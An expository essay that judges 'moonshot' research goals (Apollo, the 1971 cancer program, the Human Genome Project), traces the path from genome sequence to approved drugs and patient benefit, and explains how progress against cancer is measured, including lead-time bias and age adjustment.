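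Problems with management or funding are easier to fix than a gap in the science, because no budget can guarantee when a discovery will be made. But funding problems alone can still end a program. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant American particle accelerator, when it was half-built, even though the physics behind it was well understood. The budget analyst Matt Hourihan goes further in Inside Science's *What Makes a Modern 'Moonshot' Successful?* (2019), arguing that resources, not big goals, characterise a moonshot. That fits Apollo's budget, but it would also count any sufficiently expensive program as a moonshot, even one that failed.

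Logsdon's January 1970 list of conditions for "Apollo-like" decisions has only one technical item. When leaders commit to an objective, they must know with a high degree of probability that it is feasible. The other conditions are political: enough earlier debate to show who supports the goal, a crisis that forces a decision, and leaders with the skill to use it. These conditions mostly explain why a government starts a program and keeps funding it, though a program that loses its funding will also miss its deadline.

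### The Moon and the ghetto

Richard Nelson's question about the Moon and the slums occupied him for decades and gave his 1977 book its title, *The Moon and the Ghetto*. His fuller answer, in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (Nelson 2002), is that know-how advances quickly where people can experiment by varying one thing at a time, seeing clearly whether it helped, and repeating the result elsewhere. Aircraft designers could do this in wind tunnels and chemical engineers in pilot plants. Such tests improve both the technology and the science behind it, and inventors use that science to decide where to look next.

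Teaching has few of these advantages. A method that works in a university's model school often fails elsewhere, because nobody can specify what the teacher did or control what happens in the pupils' lives. Lasting effects may also take years to appear. Medicine does better largely because so many treatments are well-defined substances. Sailors learned that lime juice prevents scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamins. A reliable link between a precise treatment and its effect can therefore be enough, even without the basic science that explains it.

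Nelson calls heavy spending on improving practice a poor bet where understanding is weak, though he admits that scientists often make this argument in their own interest. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), he gives global warming as a prime example of a problem that badly needs new technology but where such technology has been hard to achieve.

He and the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz reduced the argument to three rules for "technological fixes" in the journal Nature in 2008. As Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* reports, research is likely to bring rapid progress on a social problem when:

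- the technology itself contains most of the cause-and-effect link between the problem and the solution;
- people can judge its effects by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial;
- the research improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccines meet all of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules. A vaccine protects people even in what they call a "notoriously dysfunctional" health system, because its effect depends mostly on the vaccine itself. Reading instruction meets none of the rules. When a problem doesn't meet the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson say, officials should describe research on it as a long-term search for knowledge with a significant chance of failure, and should not advertise quick results.

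The Apollo tests cover whether engineers can build something by a given date, but not whether it will then solve the problem people wanted solved. The rule about cause and effect covers that second question.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technological advance. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a body of theory to guide him or a standard device to improve. And a technology can satisfy every rule and still stall, because nobody can foresee all the obstacles. They would still use the rules to screen out unpromising options. Experts would score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a function F(p₁, p₂, p₃) would combine the scores. F must rise with each score, treat the rules as equally important, and equal zero if any score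 is zero.

Multiplying the three scores is a simple way to satisfy these conditions. A technology with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 then gets 0.08, whereas an average would give it 0.63. Letting one low score pull down the result seems right for a program with a deadline, in which one missing piece can stop everything. Volta's work would also have scored close to zero, even though it produced the battery, but nobody had promised the public a battery by a certain year. The rules are better at identifying reckless promises to meet a deadline than at predicting where discoveries will come from.

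### Cancer in 1971

Lasker's ally Sidney Farber told the public before the cancer act that "we are so close to a cure for cancer". He said the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into the Moon landing. Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's cancer research institute, thought an all-out effort would be like trying to land on the Moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2023) quotes both men from a 2013 article.

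Farber's optimism had some basis. In the late 1940s he had produced the first drug remissions in childhood leukaemia. By 1971 combinations of drugs were curing many patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system, and about half the children in the best leukaemia trial. The doctors who designed these treatments did not know what caused either disease. Lime juice had likewise prevented scurvy before anyone knew its cause, so it was reasonable to look for more treatments of this kind. The National Library of Medicine notes that the campaign also wanted more money for basic science.

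The weak point was the inference from a few cancers to all of them. The campaigners conceded in 1969 that drugs brought only temporary remissions against the cancers that killed the most people. Spiegelman's comparison was apt for those diseases. Doctors in 1971 had no way to work out what it would take to cure lung cancer, whereas engineers in 1961 could calculate how much propellant a Moon landing needed. Biologists did not isolate the first human cancer gene until 1982.

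Other scientists had different doubts. The Palo Alto Times' *Stanford geneticist urges research* (1971) reported that Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, thought prevention was a more promising research target than cure. Charles Edwards, a senior federal health official, wrote in 1975 that the program rested on a "politically attractive, but scientifically dubious premise". Benno Schmidt, who had chaired the Senate's panel, recalled critics accusing the panel of wanting applied research without the fundamental knowledge to make it productive. *Mission Possible?*, an account by the New York cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering, calls that charge untrue. But Craig Thompson, while president of the centre, described the Moon landing as primarily an engineering effort and expected basic scientists to resist any "Cancer Moonshot".

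The conquest of cancer also does poorly on the other tests. Doctors need years of follow-up to tell a cure from a long remission. Researchers could divide the problem into separate diseases and test treatments for each, but a drug that cures leukaemia may do nothing for a lung tumour, whereas a working Saturn engine brought the whole Moon rocket closer to completion. The National Cancer Institute could fund laboratories, but it had no power to make people stop smoking. Logsdon warned in 1970 that the Apollo approach fails when a goal requires large changes in deep-seated behaviour.

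Nobody could say which discovery another $100 million would buy, or when. Spiegelman later complained that funds for basic biology had shrunk as cancer money grew, and that cancer research could not flourish in a "biological desert". Schmidt answered in The Cancer Letter that the cancer program had increased spending on basic research, at least within the institute's own projects. Both statements could be true if other agencies were cutting back.

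In 1971 a government could reasonably have set a narrower goal, such as raising the cure rate for childhood leukaemia by a stated amount within ten years, because doctors had treatments to improve and trials to measure them. Henrekson and colleagues conclude more broadly that missions cannot solve "wicked problems", which are complex and hard even to define. That seems right for cancer as a whole, but it would be a poor reason to reject the leukaemia goal.

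### The genome in 1990

Sequencing the human genome was much more like Apollo. Biologists had known the structure of DNA since 1953 and had been able to read its letters reliably since 1977. A machine that partly automated the work went on sale in the late 1980s. Anyone could check progress by counting letters and errors, and laboratories could cut the genome into pieces and practise on yeast and worms.

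The main doubt about the Human Genome Project was whether sequencing could be done at that scale. The longest genome anyone had sequenced by 1990 belonged to a virus and had about 230,000 letters, less than a ten-thousandth of the length of the human genome. At the prices of the day, $3 billion would not have paid for the work, so the plan depended on cheaper methods. The managers made this risk visible by setting a separate target for the cost per letter, and most of the sequencing was done only after that cost had fallen.

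| Test | Moon landing, 1961 | Conquest of cancer, 1971 | Genome sequence, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science known | Yes | No, though some treatments worked without it | Yes |
| Success visible | Yes | Only after years of follow-up | Yes |
| Parts testable early | Yes | Yes, but one success may not help with the next cancer | Yes |
| One body in control | Yes | No | Partly, with two American agencies and foreign partners |
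| Money matched to the date | Yes | No, nobody could cost a cure | Yes, if the cost per letter fell |

### Judging beforehand or reading back

These answers are easy to give once we know how the programs turned out. Apollo passes every test, but this doesn't support the tests, because they were drawn from Apollo. Apollo may also have succeeded partly through luck. If the third Saturn V, which carried a crew, had failed as badly as the second, historians might now say that a landing by 1970 was never realistic.

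Still, some people did judge in advance whether a goal was feasible. Low's group called the landing feasible three months before Kennedy's speech. Logsdon published his feasibility condition almost two years before Nixon signed the cancer act, and Lederberg's doubts appeared in print while Congress was still debating the bill.

Logsdon's test was sound but too loose, since almost any problem has some part that looks technical. He thought many other programs like Apollo could pass it. He cited with approval a list of candidates by the physicist Alvin Weinberg that included poverty and all-out war, and Logsdon added aspects of health, education and housing. Education later became Nelson's standard example of a field where know-how hardly advances.

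Expert opinion is not a reliable guide either. Farber was a leading expert on cancer treatment, and both he and Spiegelman ran institutes that stood to gain from federal money. Sceptics have also been wrong. When Kennedy asked his advisers on 14 April 1961 how to catch up with the Soviets in space, Webb was cautious about a Moon landing. People ridiculed Robert Goddard, the American pioneer of liquid-fuelled rockets, some forty years before such rockets took astronauts to the Moon.

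A better check, which doesn't require knowing the outcome, is whether a detailed technical plan existed before the commitment. NASA had studied the Moon landing for two years before Kennedy promised it, and had a list of what it needed to build. For the cancer program, Congress passed the act first and told the National Cancer Institute to prepare a plan, which took more than a year. By then, according to Time's *Simply throwing money at problems does not solve anything*, many doctors were arguing that no single massive effort could conquer the disease.

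## Tracing the steps between a reached goal and a benefit

The Human Genome Project had a technical goal that its laboratories could reach, and they met it early. But the genome sequence, about three billion letters long, could not treat patients by itself. Many other people, most of them outside the project, had to do further work before anyone's health improved. For a new drug, the work runs roughly as follows.

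| Step | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Sequence | Laboratories read the DNA and publish it |
| Variant | Geneticists find a difference in DNA that is commoner in people with a disease |
| Mechanism | Biologists work out which gene the variant affects, in which cells, and what goes wrong |
| Target | A company chooses a molecule, usually a protein, for a drug to act on |
| Candidate | Chemists make a compound that acts on the target and try it in cells and animals |
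| Trials | Doctors test it in people for safety (Phase I), for signs that it works (Phase II) and in large comparisons (Phase III) |
| Approval | A regulator decides that the benefits outweigh the risks |
| Payment | An insurer or health service agrees to buy it |
| Uptake | Doctors prescribe it and patients take it |
| Health | Patients live longer or better than they would have without it |

Felici, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, describe a similar path but warn that it differs for each therapy and is largely non-linear, since a late failure can send researchers back to the start. Some benefits need fewer steps, such as a test that identifies a child's rare disease, which doesn't require a drug target or a chemist.

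### What the project delivered, and at what cost

In the mid-1980s, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that sequencing the human genome would take 100 years. According to *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that would have been about right if the technology had stayed as it was in 1985. Automated machines from Applied Biosystems made sequencing much faster. Competition from Celera, a private company led by the geneticist Craig Venter, probably also made the public project finish sooner. Celera broke the whole genome into fragments and used computers to reassemble it, while the public project mapped the chromosomes before sequencing them, and both methods worked.

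The June 2000 draft of the human genome had more than 150,000 gaps. The April 2003 version had fewer than 400, according to *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the National Human Genome Research Institute, the part of NIH that led the American work. The average letter in the draft sat in an unbroken stretch of 81,900 letters. By 2003 the stretch was 27 million letters, which made it much easier to search a region for a faulty gene. Researchers closed the remaining gaps in 2022.

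NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) reports that the American share of the project cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, less than the $3 billion Congress had expected. Most of this money paid for better machines, maps, the genomes of mice and other organisms, ethics research, and management, rather than sequencing human DNA. NHGRI estimates that the draft cost about $300 million worldwide and that finishing it cost another $150 million. Including the preparatory work, the first human sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

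Free access to the data sped up the next step almost at once. Collins recalled that his laboratory and several others found the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989 after spending years and an estimated $50 million. By 2010, he wrote, a good graduate student with an internet connection, some DNA samples and ordinary equipment could find it in a few days.

The cost of sequencing a human-sized genome also fell, from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, according to NHGRI figures reproduced in DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. The steepest fall came in 2008, when the institute's laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. UMGC, the University of Minnesota's genomics centre, now advertises a chemical cost of $60 per genome, which is only part of the total. NHGRI notes that even the $500 figure excludes quality control and interpreting the result.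 NHGRI's figures therefore show how the cost of the first step in the table fell, but almost nothing about the other steps.

### Why common diseases resisted

Geneticists made quick progress on rare diseases caused by a fault in a single gene. They knew of fewer than 100 human disease genes in 1990 and more than 1,400 by 2003. But heart disease, diabetes and most other common illnesses usually do not have a single-gene cause.

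Researchers study common illnesses mainly through genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of people with and without a disease at a very large number of positions. With a million independent tests, the usual threshold of one in twenty would produce 50,000 false positives, so researchers accept only results with a probability below 5 × 10⁻⁸ of arising by chance. These studies have found many variants, but most raise a person's risk only slightly. In one early test, a team in Boston tried to use 101 variants statistically linked to heart disease to predict which of 19,000 women would develop it over twelve years, but the variants were of no use, according to a 2010 news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

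By 2010, the known variants together explained only a small fraction of the heritability of common diseases. *Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that comes from the summed effects of inherited genetic differences. Researchers traditionally estimated it from how closely relatives resemble one another. Geneticists called the unexplained part "missing heritability". Collins acknowledged the problem when he described the consequences for clinical medicine as "modest", though he expected most of the missing part to turn up as sequencing improved.

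Much of the missing heritability has been found. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the whole genomes of 347,630 British people to measure the joint contribution of 40 million variants to 34 traits and diseases. On average, these variants accounted for about 88 per cent of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same database. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points and rare ones 20. The results varied by trait. For height, heritability was 0.71 when estimated from genomes and 0.88 from relatives. For type 2 diabetes, the estimates were 0.40 and 0.60, with wide margins of error.

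People still argue about the remainder. Twin studies usually give higher estimates of heritability than DNA studies. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* attributes the difference to twin studies, which it says count some effects of shared surroundings as effects of genes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* observes that both camps accept the new study but disagree about what it settles.

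This argument matters less for medicine than it may seem, because a drug developer needs to know which gene to act on, and an estimate of the combined effect of many variants doesn't identify one. Wainschtein and colleagues could estimate the combined effect of 40 million variants without knowing which ones had an effect. When they searched for individual associations in a slightly larger sample, they found 11,243 involving common variants and 886 involving rare ones, across all 34 traits.

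Finding the gene is harder because most of the relevant variants lie in DNA that does not code for proteins. In the same data, this DNA, which some of the project's early critics had thought hardly worth reading, accounted for 83 per cent of the heritability that the genomes captured. A variant there often turns a gene up or down in particular cells, and that gene may not be the nearest one. Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, trained a machine-learning model to match variants to genes, and it beat the simple rule of choosing the nearest gene. They checked it against a list of genes that researchers already accepted as causes, which are probably the easier cases. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* used a stricter test, whether the chosen genes became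 the targets of approved drugs for 445 diseases. On that test, an Open Targets scoring method of the same kind did no better than the nearest-gene rule.

A gene whose variants have small effects can still be a good drug target. Common variants near the HMGCR gene change cholesterol only a little, but statins, which block the protein it encodes, are among the most widely used medicines in the world. The variants change the protein's activity slightly, whereas a drug can nearly shut it down.

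### From a gene to an approved drug

After choosing a target, a company must make a compound that reaches it without doing too much harm elsewhere. Many compounds fail at this stage, and success in animals only weakly predicts success in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* follows up 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries. One study in five led to human trials for the same or a related use. Of 83 drugs with a known outcome, regulators had approved three as new drugs for the use tested in animals, and another four with qualifications. Developing drugs for acute injuries is notoriously difficult, so success rates may be higher in other areas.

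About one in ten drugs that enter Phase I is approved. Felici and colleagues attribute roughly half of all failures to drugs that do not work and a quarter to drugs that are not safe. They estimate that each successful drug takes 10 to 15 years and costs more than $2 billion. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization* estimates that 60 per cent of that money is spent on failures, while *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* puts the share at about 75 per cent.

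The trials are not getting faster. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the median time from the first human trial to the end of clinical development was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024. It rose to 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), a webinar by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. IQVIA blames slow patient recruitment, long trials and idle time between trials.

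Genetics could help by steering companies towards targets that really do cause disease. The best-known evidence for this comes from Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*. They took 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database and checked whether independent genetic research had linked the gene to that disease or a very similar one. They then calculated the relative success:

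RS = P(approval, given genetic support) / P(approval, given none)

counting from Phase I. The answer was 2.6. The advantage was largest in Phases II and III, where doctors find out whether a drug works, and almost absent in Phase I. It was 3.7 for single-gene diseases, where researchers can be surer which gene is responsible.

Programs with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it, but many still fail. If one program in ten succeeds overall and one in twenty has genetic support, supported programs succeed about 24 per cent of the time and the others about 9 per cent.

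Newer work mostly confirms the figure. Tsepilov and colleagues, with far more genetic data, obtained 2.76. But part of the list used to train their model came from targets in advanced clinical trials, so the model may have been trained partly on the outcomes it was later tested on. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced the original analysis and got 2.63. When they replaced the commercial database with a broad pool of public trial records, the ratio dropped to about 1.5. Part of the drop arose because 36 per cent of pairs in the pooled records counted as successes, against 14 per cent before. At that higher rate, even perfect prediction could not score much above 2.8. But the odds ratio, which is less sensitive to this problem, also fell a little.

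A more serious limitation is that most of these studies are retrospective. Researchers usually found the genetic evidence after the drug program had begun, so the ratio shows that good targets tend to have genetic support, but not what happens when companies choose targets because of it. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* describes the size of the advantage from choosing targets this way as unclear. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) did test whether genetic evidence predicted later successes, and found that it did for single-gene diseases.

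The ratio also does not measure how many genetic discoveries turn into drugs. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues counted 19 genes in which a single fault can cause the disease or a related condition, and four of them were targets of marketed drugs. Of the 217 genes that association studies had linked to diabetes before 2020, only one was a drug target that lacked single-gene evidence. The same was true of two of the 645 genes added since.

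A gene may also be a poor drug target because it has too many functions. Tsepilov and colleagues found that 64 per cent of the genes linked to any disease were linked to at least two, and that the genes with the most links were over-represented among the targets of programs that companies had stopped for safety reasons. Researchers can therefore use the same genetic data to identify a possible target and to find reasons to avoid it.

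### One cholesterol drug, from gene to patient

Evolocumab, which the American company Amgen sells as Repatha, passed through every step within fifteen years.

| Date | Step | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Variant | Researchers in France trace very high cholesterol in some families to mutations in a gene called PCSK9 |
| 2005–2006 | Mechanism and target | Researchers in Dallas find that Black Americans with a disabled copy of the gene have low cholesterol and 88 per cent less coronary heart disease |
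| 2009 | Candidate | Amgen scientists lower cholesterol in monkeys with an antibody that blocks the PCSK9 protein |
| By 2010 | Trials | Tests of PCSK9 antibodies in people are under way |
| 2013 | Trials | Phase III begins |
| August 2015 | Approval | US regulators approve evolocumab |
| 2015–2016 | Payment | American insurers approve fewer than half of the prescriptions for drugs of this type |
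| March 2017 | Health | A trial of 27,564 patients shows fewer heart attacks and strokes |
| October 2018 | Payment | Amgen cuts the US list price from about $14,000 a year to $5,850 |

The mechanism was unusually clear. The PCSK9 protein destroys the receptors that the liver uses to remove cholesterol from the blood, so blocking it leaves more receptors at work. People born with a disabled copy of the gene had lived with a similar effect all their lives, and they were healthy. Few drug targets have such good evidence that blocking them is both useful and safe.

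The benefit was nonetheless smaller than the genetics might suggest. Over about two years, 9.8 per cent of patients on evolocumab had a heart attack, a stroke or another of the events the trial counted, compared with 11.3 per cent on placebo. Doctors had to treat about 67 people to prevent one such event, and deaths did not fall in that time. The people with a disabled gene had had low cholesterol since birth, while all of the trial's patients already had diseased arteries and most were taking statins, so people who start treatment earlier may benefit more.

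After the science had succeeded, payment problems kept many patients from getting the drug. Ann Marie Navar and colleagues followed 45,029 Americans who were prescribed evolocumab or its rival alirocumab in the drugs' first year on the market. Insurers eventually approved 47 per cent of the prescriptions, but about a third of the approved patients never collected the drug, often because of their own share of the cost, so only 31 per cent of all the patients received it.

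Low use after approval is common. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* tracks 190 medicines that reached the market between 2004 and 2011. Only 49 per cent entered the 3,000 top-ranked products within ten years, which is not a demanding standard. Sales are an imperfect measure of benefit, since a drug for a rare disease can save its few patients but sell very little.

Evolocumab was also fast, taking twelve years from genetic finding to approval. Minikel and colleagues cite an average of 21 years for drugs that began with a genetic finding, with thirteen of those years coming before the first human trial. Felici and colleagues cite a median of 25 years. These figures may be too low for recent discoveries. Association studies became common only around 2007, so any of their discoveries that take thirty years to produce a drug cannot be in the data yet.

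### What had reached patients by 2026

Cancer patients benefited early, but not always because of the project. Collins's examples in 2010 included trastuzumab for breast cancer and imatinib for a form of leukaemia. US regulators approved trastuzumab in 1998 and imatinib in May 2001, before the sequence was complete, and scientists had found both drugs' targets by older methods. The project's contribution to vemurafenib is clearer. In 2002 a team at the Sanger Institute near Cambridge used the new sequence to search tumours for mutations and found that many melanomas have a fault in a gene called BRAF. Regulators approved vemurafenib, which blocks the faulty protein, in 2011.

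An association study eventually led to a treatment for sickle-cell disease, which critics had cited as evidence that knowing a mutation does not produce a cure. In 2007 and 2008 geneticists linked the gene BCL11A, which is not the gene that causes the disease, to the amount of fetal haemoglobin in adults' blood. Fetal haemoglobin can do the work of the faulty adult kind, but BCL11A switches it off after birth. The treatment, Casgevy, edits a patient's own stem cells so that they make fetal haemoglobin again. British and American regulators approved it in late 2023, making it the first approved medicine based on gene editing.

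Casgevy's American list price is $2.2 million, and patients need chemotherapy and weeks in hospital. Only a few dozen people received it in the first year and a half. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug that they had designed for his mutation within about six months of his diagnosis. It is too early to say how many other patients could be treated this way.

Diagnosis has improved for more people than treatment has. In a pilot of England's 100,000 Genomes Project, doctors reported in 2021 that whole-genome sequencing had identified the cause in a quarter of patients with undiagnosed rare diseases. About a quarter of those diagnoses immediately affected decisions about care. For the other families, a diagnosis may end years of tests and help them plan for more children, but it does not treat the illness.

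Hospitals are also starting to sequence babies who appear healthy. The Generation Study in England aims to test 100,000 newborns for more than 200 treatable conditions. In June 2025 the British government said it wanted to offer sequencing to every newborn in England within ten years. A positive result helps only if a doctor confirms it and the child receives a treatment that works better when it starts early. The long-term results won't be known for years, because many of the conditions appear gradually.

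Genetic tests can also make old drugs safer. People with the HLA-B\*57:01 variant can react dangerously to the HIV drug abacavir, and a test before the first dose avoids this. Felici and colleagues report that 58 per cent of patients in the UK receive at least one drug whose effects depend on a known variant. These patients might benefit from testing, but far fewer than 58 per cent have had a test.

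### Finding the slowest step

If step i takes tᵢ years, all n steps take T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ years, and a program that makes step i run k times faster saves tᵢ(1 − 1/k) years. If a share pᵢ of projects survives step i, the share that reaches patients is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. The slowest step can therefore be different from the step where the most projects fail, and the two need different remedies.

Minikel and colleagues cite average lags for a successful drug of about thirteen years from the genetic finding to the first human trial, then about eight more until approval. Halving the first period would cut the total from 21 years to 14.5, while halving the second would cut it only to 17. Doubling the success rate in trials would deliver twice as many drugs, but no sooner. Faster sequencing would save almost no time, since the newest machines already finish a run in under a day.

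An assessor can collect such figures for another program by taking several products that have already reached users and dating every step, as in the table for evolocumab. Separating working time from waiting time helps. Recruiting patients may be slow because the disease is rare, which is hard to change, or because few hospitals take part, which money can fix. Failed projects belong in the sample too, because products that reached the market probably had an easier path than most.

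Another way to find the slow step is to look at where unfinished work accumulates. Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have taken only 1.1 per cent of genetically supported pairings of a gene and a disease into human trials. Geneticists are evidently producing leads much faster than drug developers can use them. Most proteins are hard for any drug to act on, however, so many of the leads will be useless and the backlog overstates the number of missed opportunities. The backlog is also smaller in some fields. In cancer, companies have tried 44 per cent of the supported pairings that involve kinases, a family of proteins that chemists know how to block, so delays there are more likely to occur at later steps.

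Neither the slowest step nor its length is fixed. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. Researchers had already studied related viruses and the vaccine technology for years, governments paid for factories before the trial results were in, and companies overlapped trials they would normally run one after another. Volunteers and infections were also plentiful, so the trials produced results within months. An Alzheimer's drug trial cannot be this quick, however large its budget, because patients decline slowly.

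The last thing to establish is who controls the slowest step. By 2016, insurers controlled that step for evolocumab because they decided whether to approve claims, and cheaper sequencing could not have helped the patients they refused.

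## Measuring the benefit and scoring dated goals

After a treatment reaches patients, someone still has to find out whether it made them healthier, and the answer can depend on the measure. For forty years, doctors and statisticians have argued about how to measure progress against cancer. Cancer officials and charities have also repeatedly set dated targets, which leaves an unusually long list of goals to score.

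### Incidence, survival and mortality

*Incidence* is the number of new cases per 100,000 people in a year, and *mortality* is the number of deaths per 100,000. Both cover the whole population. *Five-year survival* covers only people diagnosed with cancer, and is the share of them who are alive five years after diagnosis. It changes when doctors find cancer in different people or find it sooner, even if nobody lives longer.

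Suppose 1,000 people have a tumour that will kill each of them at 70. If doctors find it when symptoms appear at 67, five-year survival is zero. If screening finds it at 64, five-year survival is 100 per cent because everybody is still alive at 69, but all 1,000 people still die at 70. Statisticians call this effect *lead-time bias*.

Screening also finds tumours that would never have caused harm, a problem called *overdiagnosis*. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients with dangerous cancers survive for five years, a rate of 40 per cent. A new test then finds harmless tumours in another 500 people, who all survive. Five-year survival rises to 60 per cent, or 900 of 1,500 patients, but the number of deaths is still 600.

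Real statistics show similar effects. In 1974 the wives of the American President and Vice President disclosed that they had breast cancer, and many women went for screening. Bailar and Smith (1986), in *Progress Against Cancer?*, point out that the reported incidence of breast cancer jumped that year and then dropped back, with no matching change in deaths. They also describe trials of lung cancer screening in which the screened group had more cancers, earlier diagnoses and much better survival, but about as many deaths. According to Bailar and Gornik (1997), in *Cancer Undefeated*, the reported incidence of prostate cancer doubled between 1974 and 1990 as companies promoted a new blood test, but mortality hardly changed.

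Published figures usually give *relative survival*, which allows for deaths from other causes. If 63 of 100 patients are alive after five years, and 90 of 100 similar people in the general population would be, relative survival is 63/90, or 70 per cent. This corrects for age but not for earlier diagnosis or overdiagnosis.

Survival is still a good measure in a randomised trial, because it is counted from the same point in both groups. It is less reliable for comparing different years or countries. The National Cancer Institute itself warned of this in 2007, when its explainer *Survival & Mortality* said that prostate screening had probably inflated survival rates.

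Mortality has weaknesses too. It lags behind improvements in treatment, it leaves out pain and disability, and a fall does not show whether fewer people got cancer or more patients recovered. But if a program has promised fewer deaths, mortality is the right measure.

### Choosing a standard population

Cancer kills far more old people than young ones, so an ageing country will have more cancer deaths even if the risk at every age stays the same. Statisticians correct for this by calculating a death rate for each age group and then taking a weighted average:

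adjusted rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r is the death rate in an age group and w is that group's share of a fixed *standard population*, such as the American population of 1990. The choice of standard population hardly matters when the rates at all ages move together, but it can reverse the trend when some rise and others fall, as in this invented example.

| Deaths per 100,000 | First year | Later year | Change |
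|---|---|---|---|
| People under 55 | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| People 55 and over | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |
| Adjusted to a young standard (90% under 55) | 190 | 182 | −4% |
| Adjusted to an older standard (70% under 55) | 370 | 386 | +4% |

American cancer rates did diverge in this way. Bailar and Gornik report that between 1970 and 1994 mortality fell by about 25 per cent among people under 55 and rose by 15 to 20 per cent among older people. They adjusted their figures to the 1990 population. The government and the American Cancer Society used the younger populations of 1940 and 1970 when they announced a decline in cancer deaths in 1996. Bailar and Gornik objected that the 1940 standard made the recent trend look too good.

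Rates on different standards also cannot be compared directly. The cancer death rate fell throughout the five years from 1994 to 1999. However, the 1994 rate was 200.9 on the 1990 standard, and the 1999 rate was 200.8 on the 2000 standard, which the government adopted later. Comparing these two figures would hide the decline.

### Bailar and his critics

John Bailar, a biostatistician then at Harvard, and the epidemiologist Elaine Smith assessed progress against cancer from 1950 to 1982. They wrote that a person could give any impression from overwhelming success to disaster by choosing among the measures. Between 1962 and 1982 the number of cancer deaths rose by 56 per cent, the unadjusted death rate by 25 per cent and the age-adjusted rate by 8.7 per cent. Yet five-year relative survival among white patients improved from 46.8 per cent for those diagnosed in 1973 to 49.2 per cent for those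 diagnosed in 1978.

They chose age-adjusted mortality for all cancers combined because death records were more reliable than diagnoses, and a single total prevented anyone from reporting only the cancers with improving results. They concluded that, by this measure, 35 years of effort focused mostly on treatment "must be judged a qualified failure". They wanted more research on prevention, even if that meant less research on treatment.

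Some colleagues argued that lung cancer should be left out, because smoking caused most of it and its rise hid progress against other cancers. Bailar and Smith found that excluding it turned an 8 per cent rise in cancer mortality since 1950 into a 13 per cent fall. But deaths from stomach and cervical cancer had been dropping for reasons that had little to do with treatment. When they excluded those as well, the change was less than 1 per cent.

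The New England Journal of Medicine, which had published the article, printed many letters about it. Vincent DeVita, the director of the National Cancer Institute, and David Korn of Stanford University objected that deaths in 1982 reflected earlier medical care. Many of those patients had been diagnosed between 1972 and 1975, when the extra money from the cancer act had only begun to arrive. Ezra Greenspan, a New York oncologist, added that doctors had not widely used chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery until the 1980s. Bailar and Smith answered that most people who die of cancer do so within two or three years of diagnosis, so any major improvement by 1981 should have been visible in the 1983 figures.

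Deborah del Junco and John Annegers of the University of Texas criticized the summary rate itself. Between 1950 and 1980 mortality had fallen in every age group from 30 to 49 and risen in every older one, and they argued that no average should combine opposite trends. They also suspected that doctors in 1950 had missed many cancers in old people, which would make the later rise look larger than it was. Bailar and Smith replied that these percentages were misleading. The 31 per cent fall among people in their early thirties meant about 8 fewer deaths per 100,000, while the 21 per cent rise among people in their late sixties meant 125 more.

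Another critic, R. P. Wise of the Food and Drug Administration, proposed counting the years of life lost before age 65. By that measure, the loss from cancer fell by 4.1 per cent between 1979 and 1984. The dispute was partly about values. Most people would agree that someone who dies at 30 loses more years than someone who dies at 80, but Wise's measure gave no weight to deaths after 65, when most cancer deaths occur. Bailar and Smith said that nobody should adopt such a measure unless the public understood and accepted what it implied.

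The Senate then asked the National Cancer Institute to convene a committee on how to measure progress. In 1990 the committee recommended three kinds of evidence: direct measures such as mortality, incidence and survival, which it treated as central; early signs such as a fall in smoking; and advances in knowledge. The last two are useful when a program's results are years away, but they are forecasts of a benefit and can be wrong.

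In 1997 Bailar updated the analysis with Heather Gornik. Age-adjusted cancer mortality was 6.0 per cent higher in 1994 than in 1970, at 200.9 deaths per 100,000 people compared with 189.6. It had also risen faster after the cancer act than before it, by about 0.3 per cent a year from 1975 to 1993 compared with 0.1 per cent from 1950 to 1975. Bailar and Gornik fully credited better treatment with halving death rates from childhood cancer. However, children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993, so even a complete cure would barely have reduced the total.

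They also noticed that the rate had peaked at 203.0 in 1991 and dropped by 1 per cent since. They expected the decline to continue, mainly because Americans had been giving up smoking.

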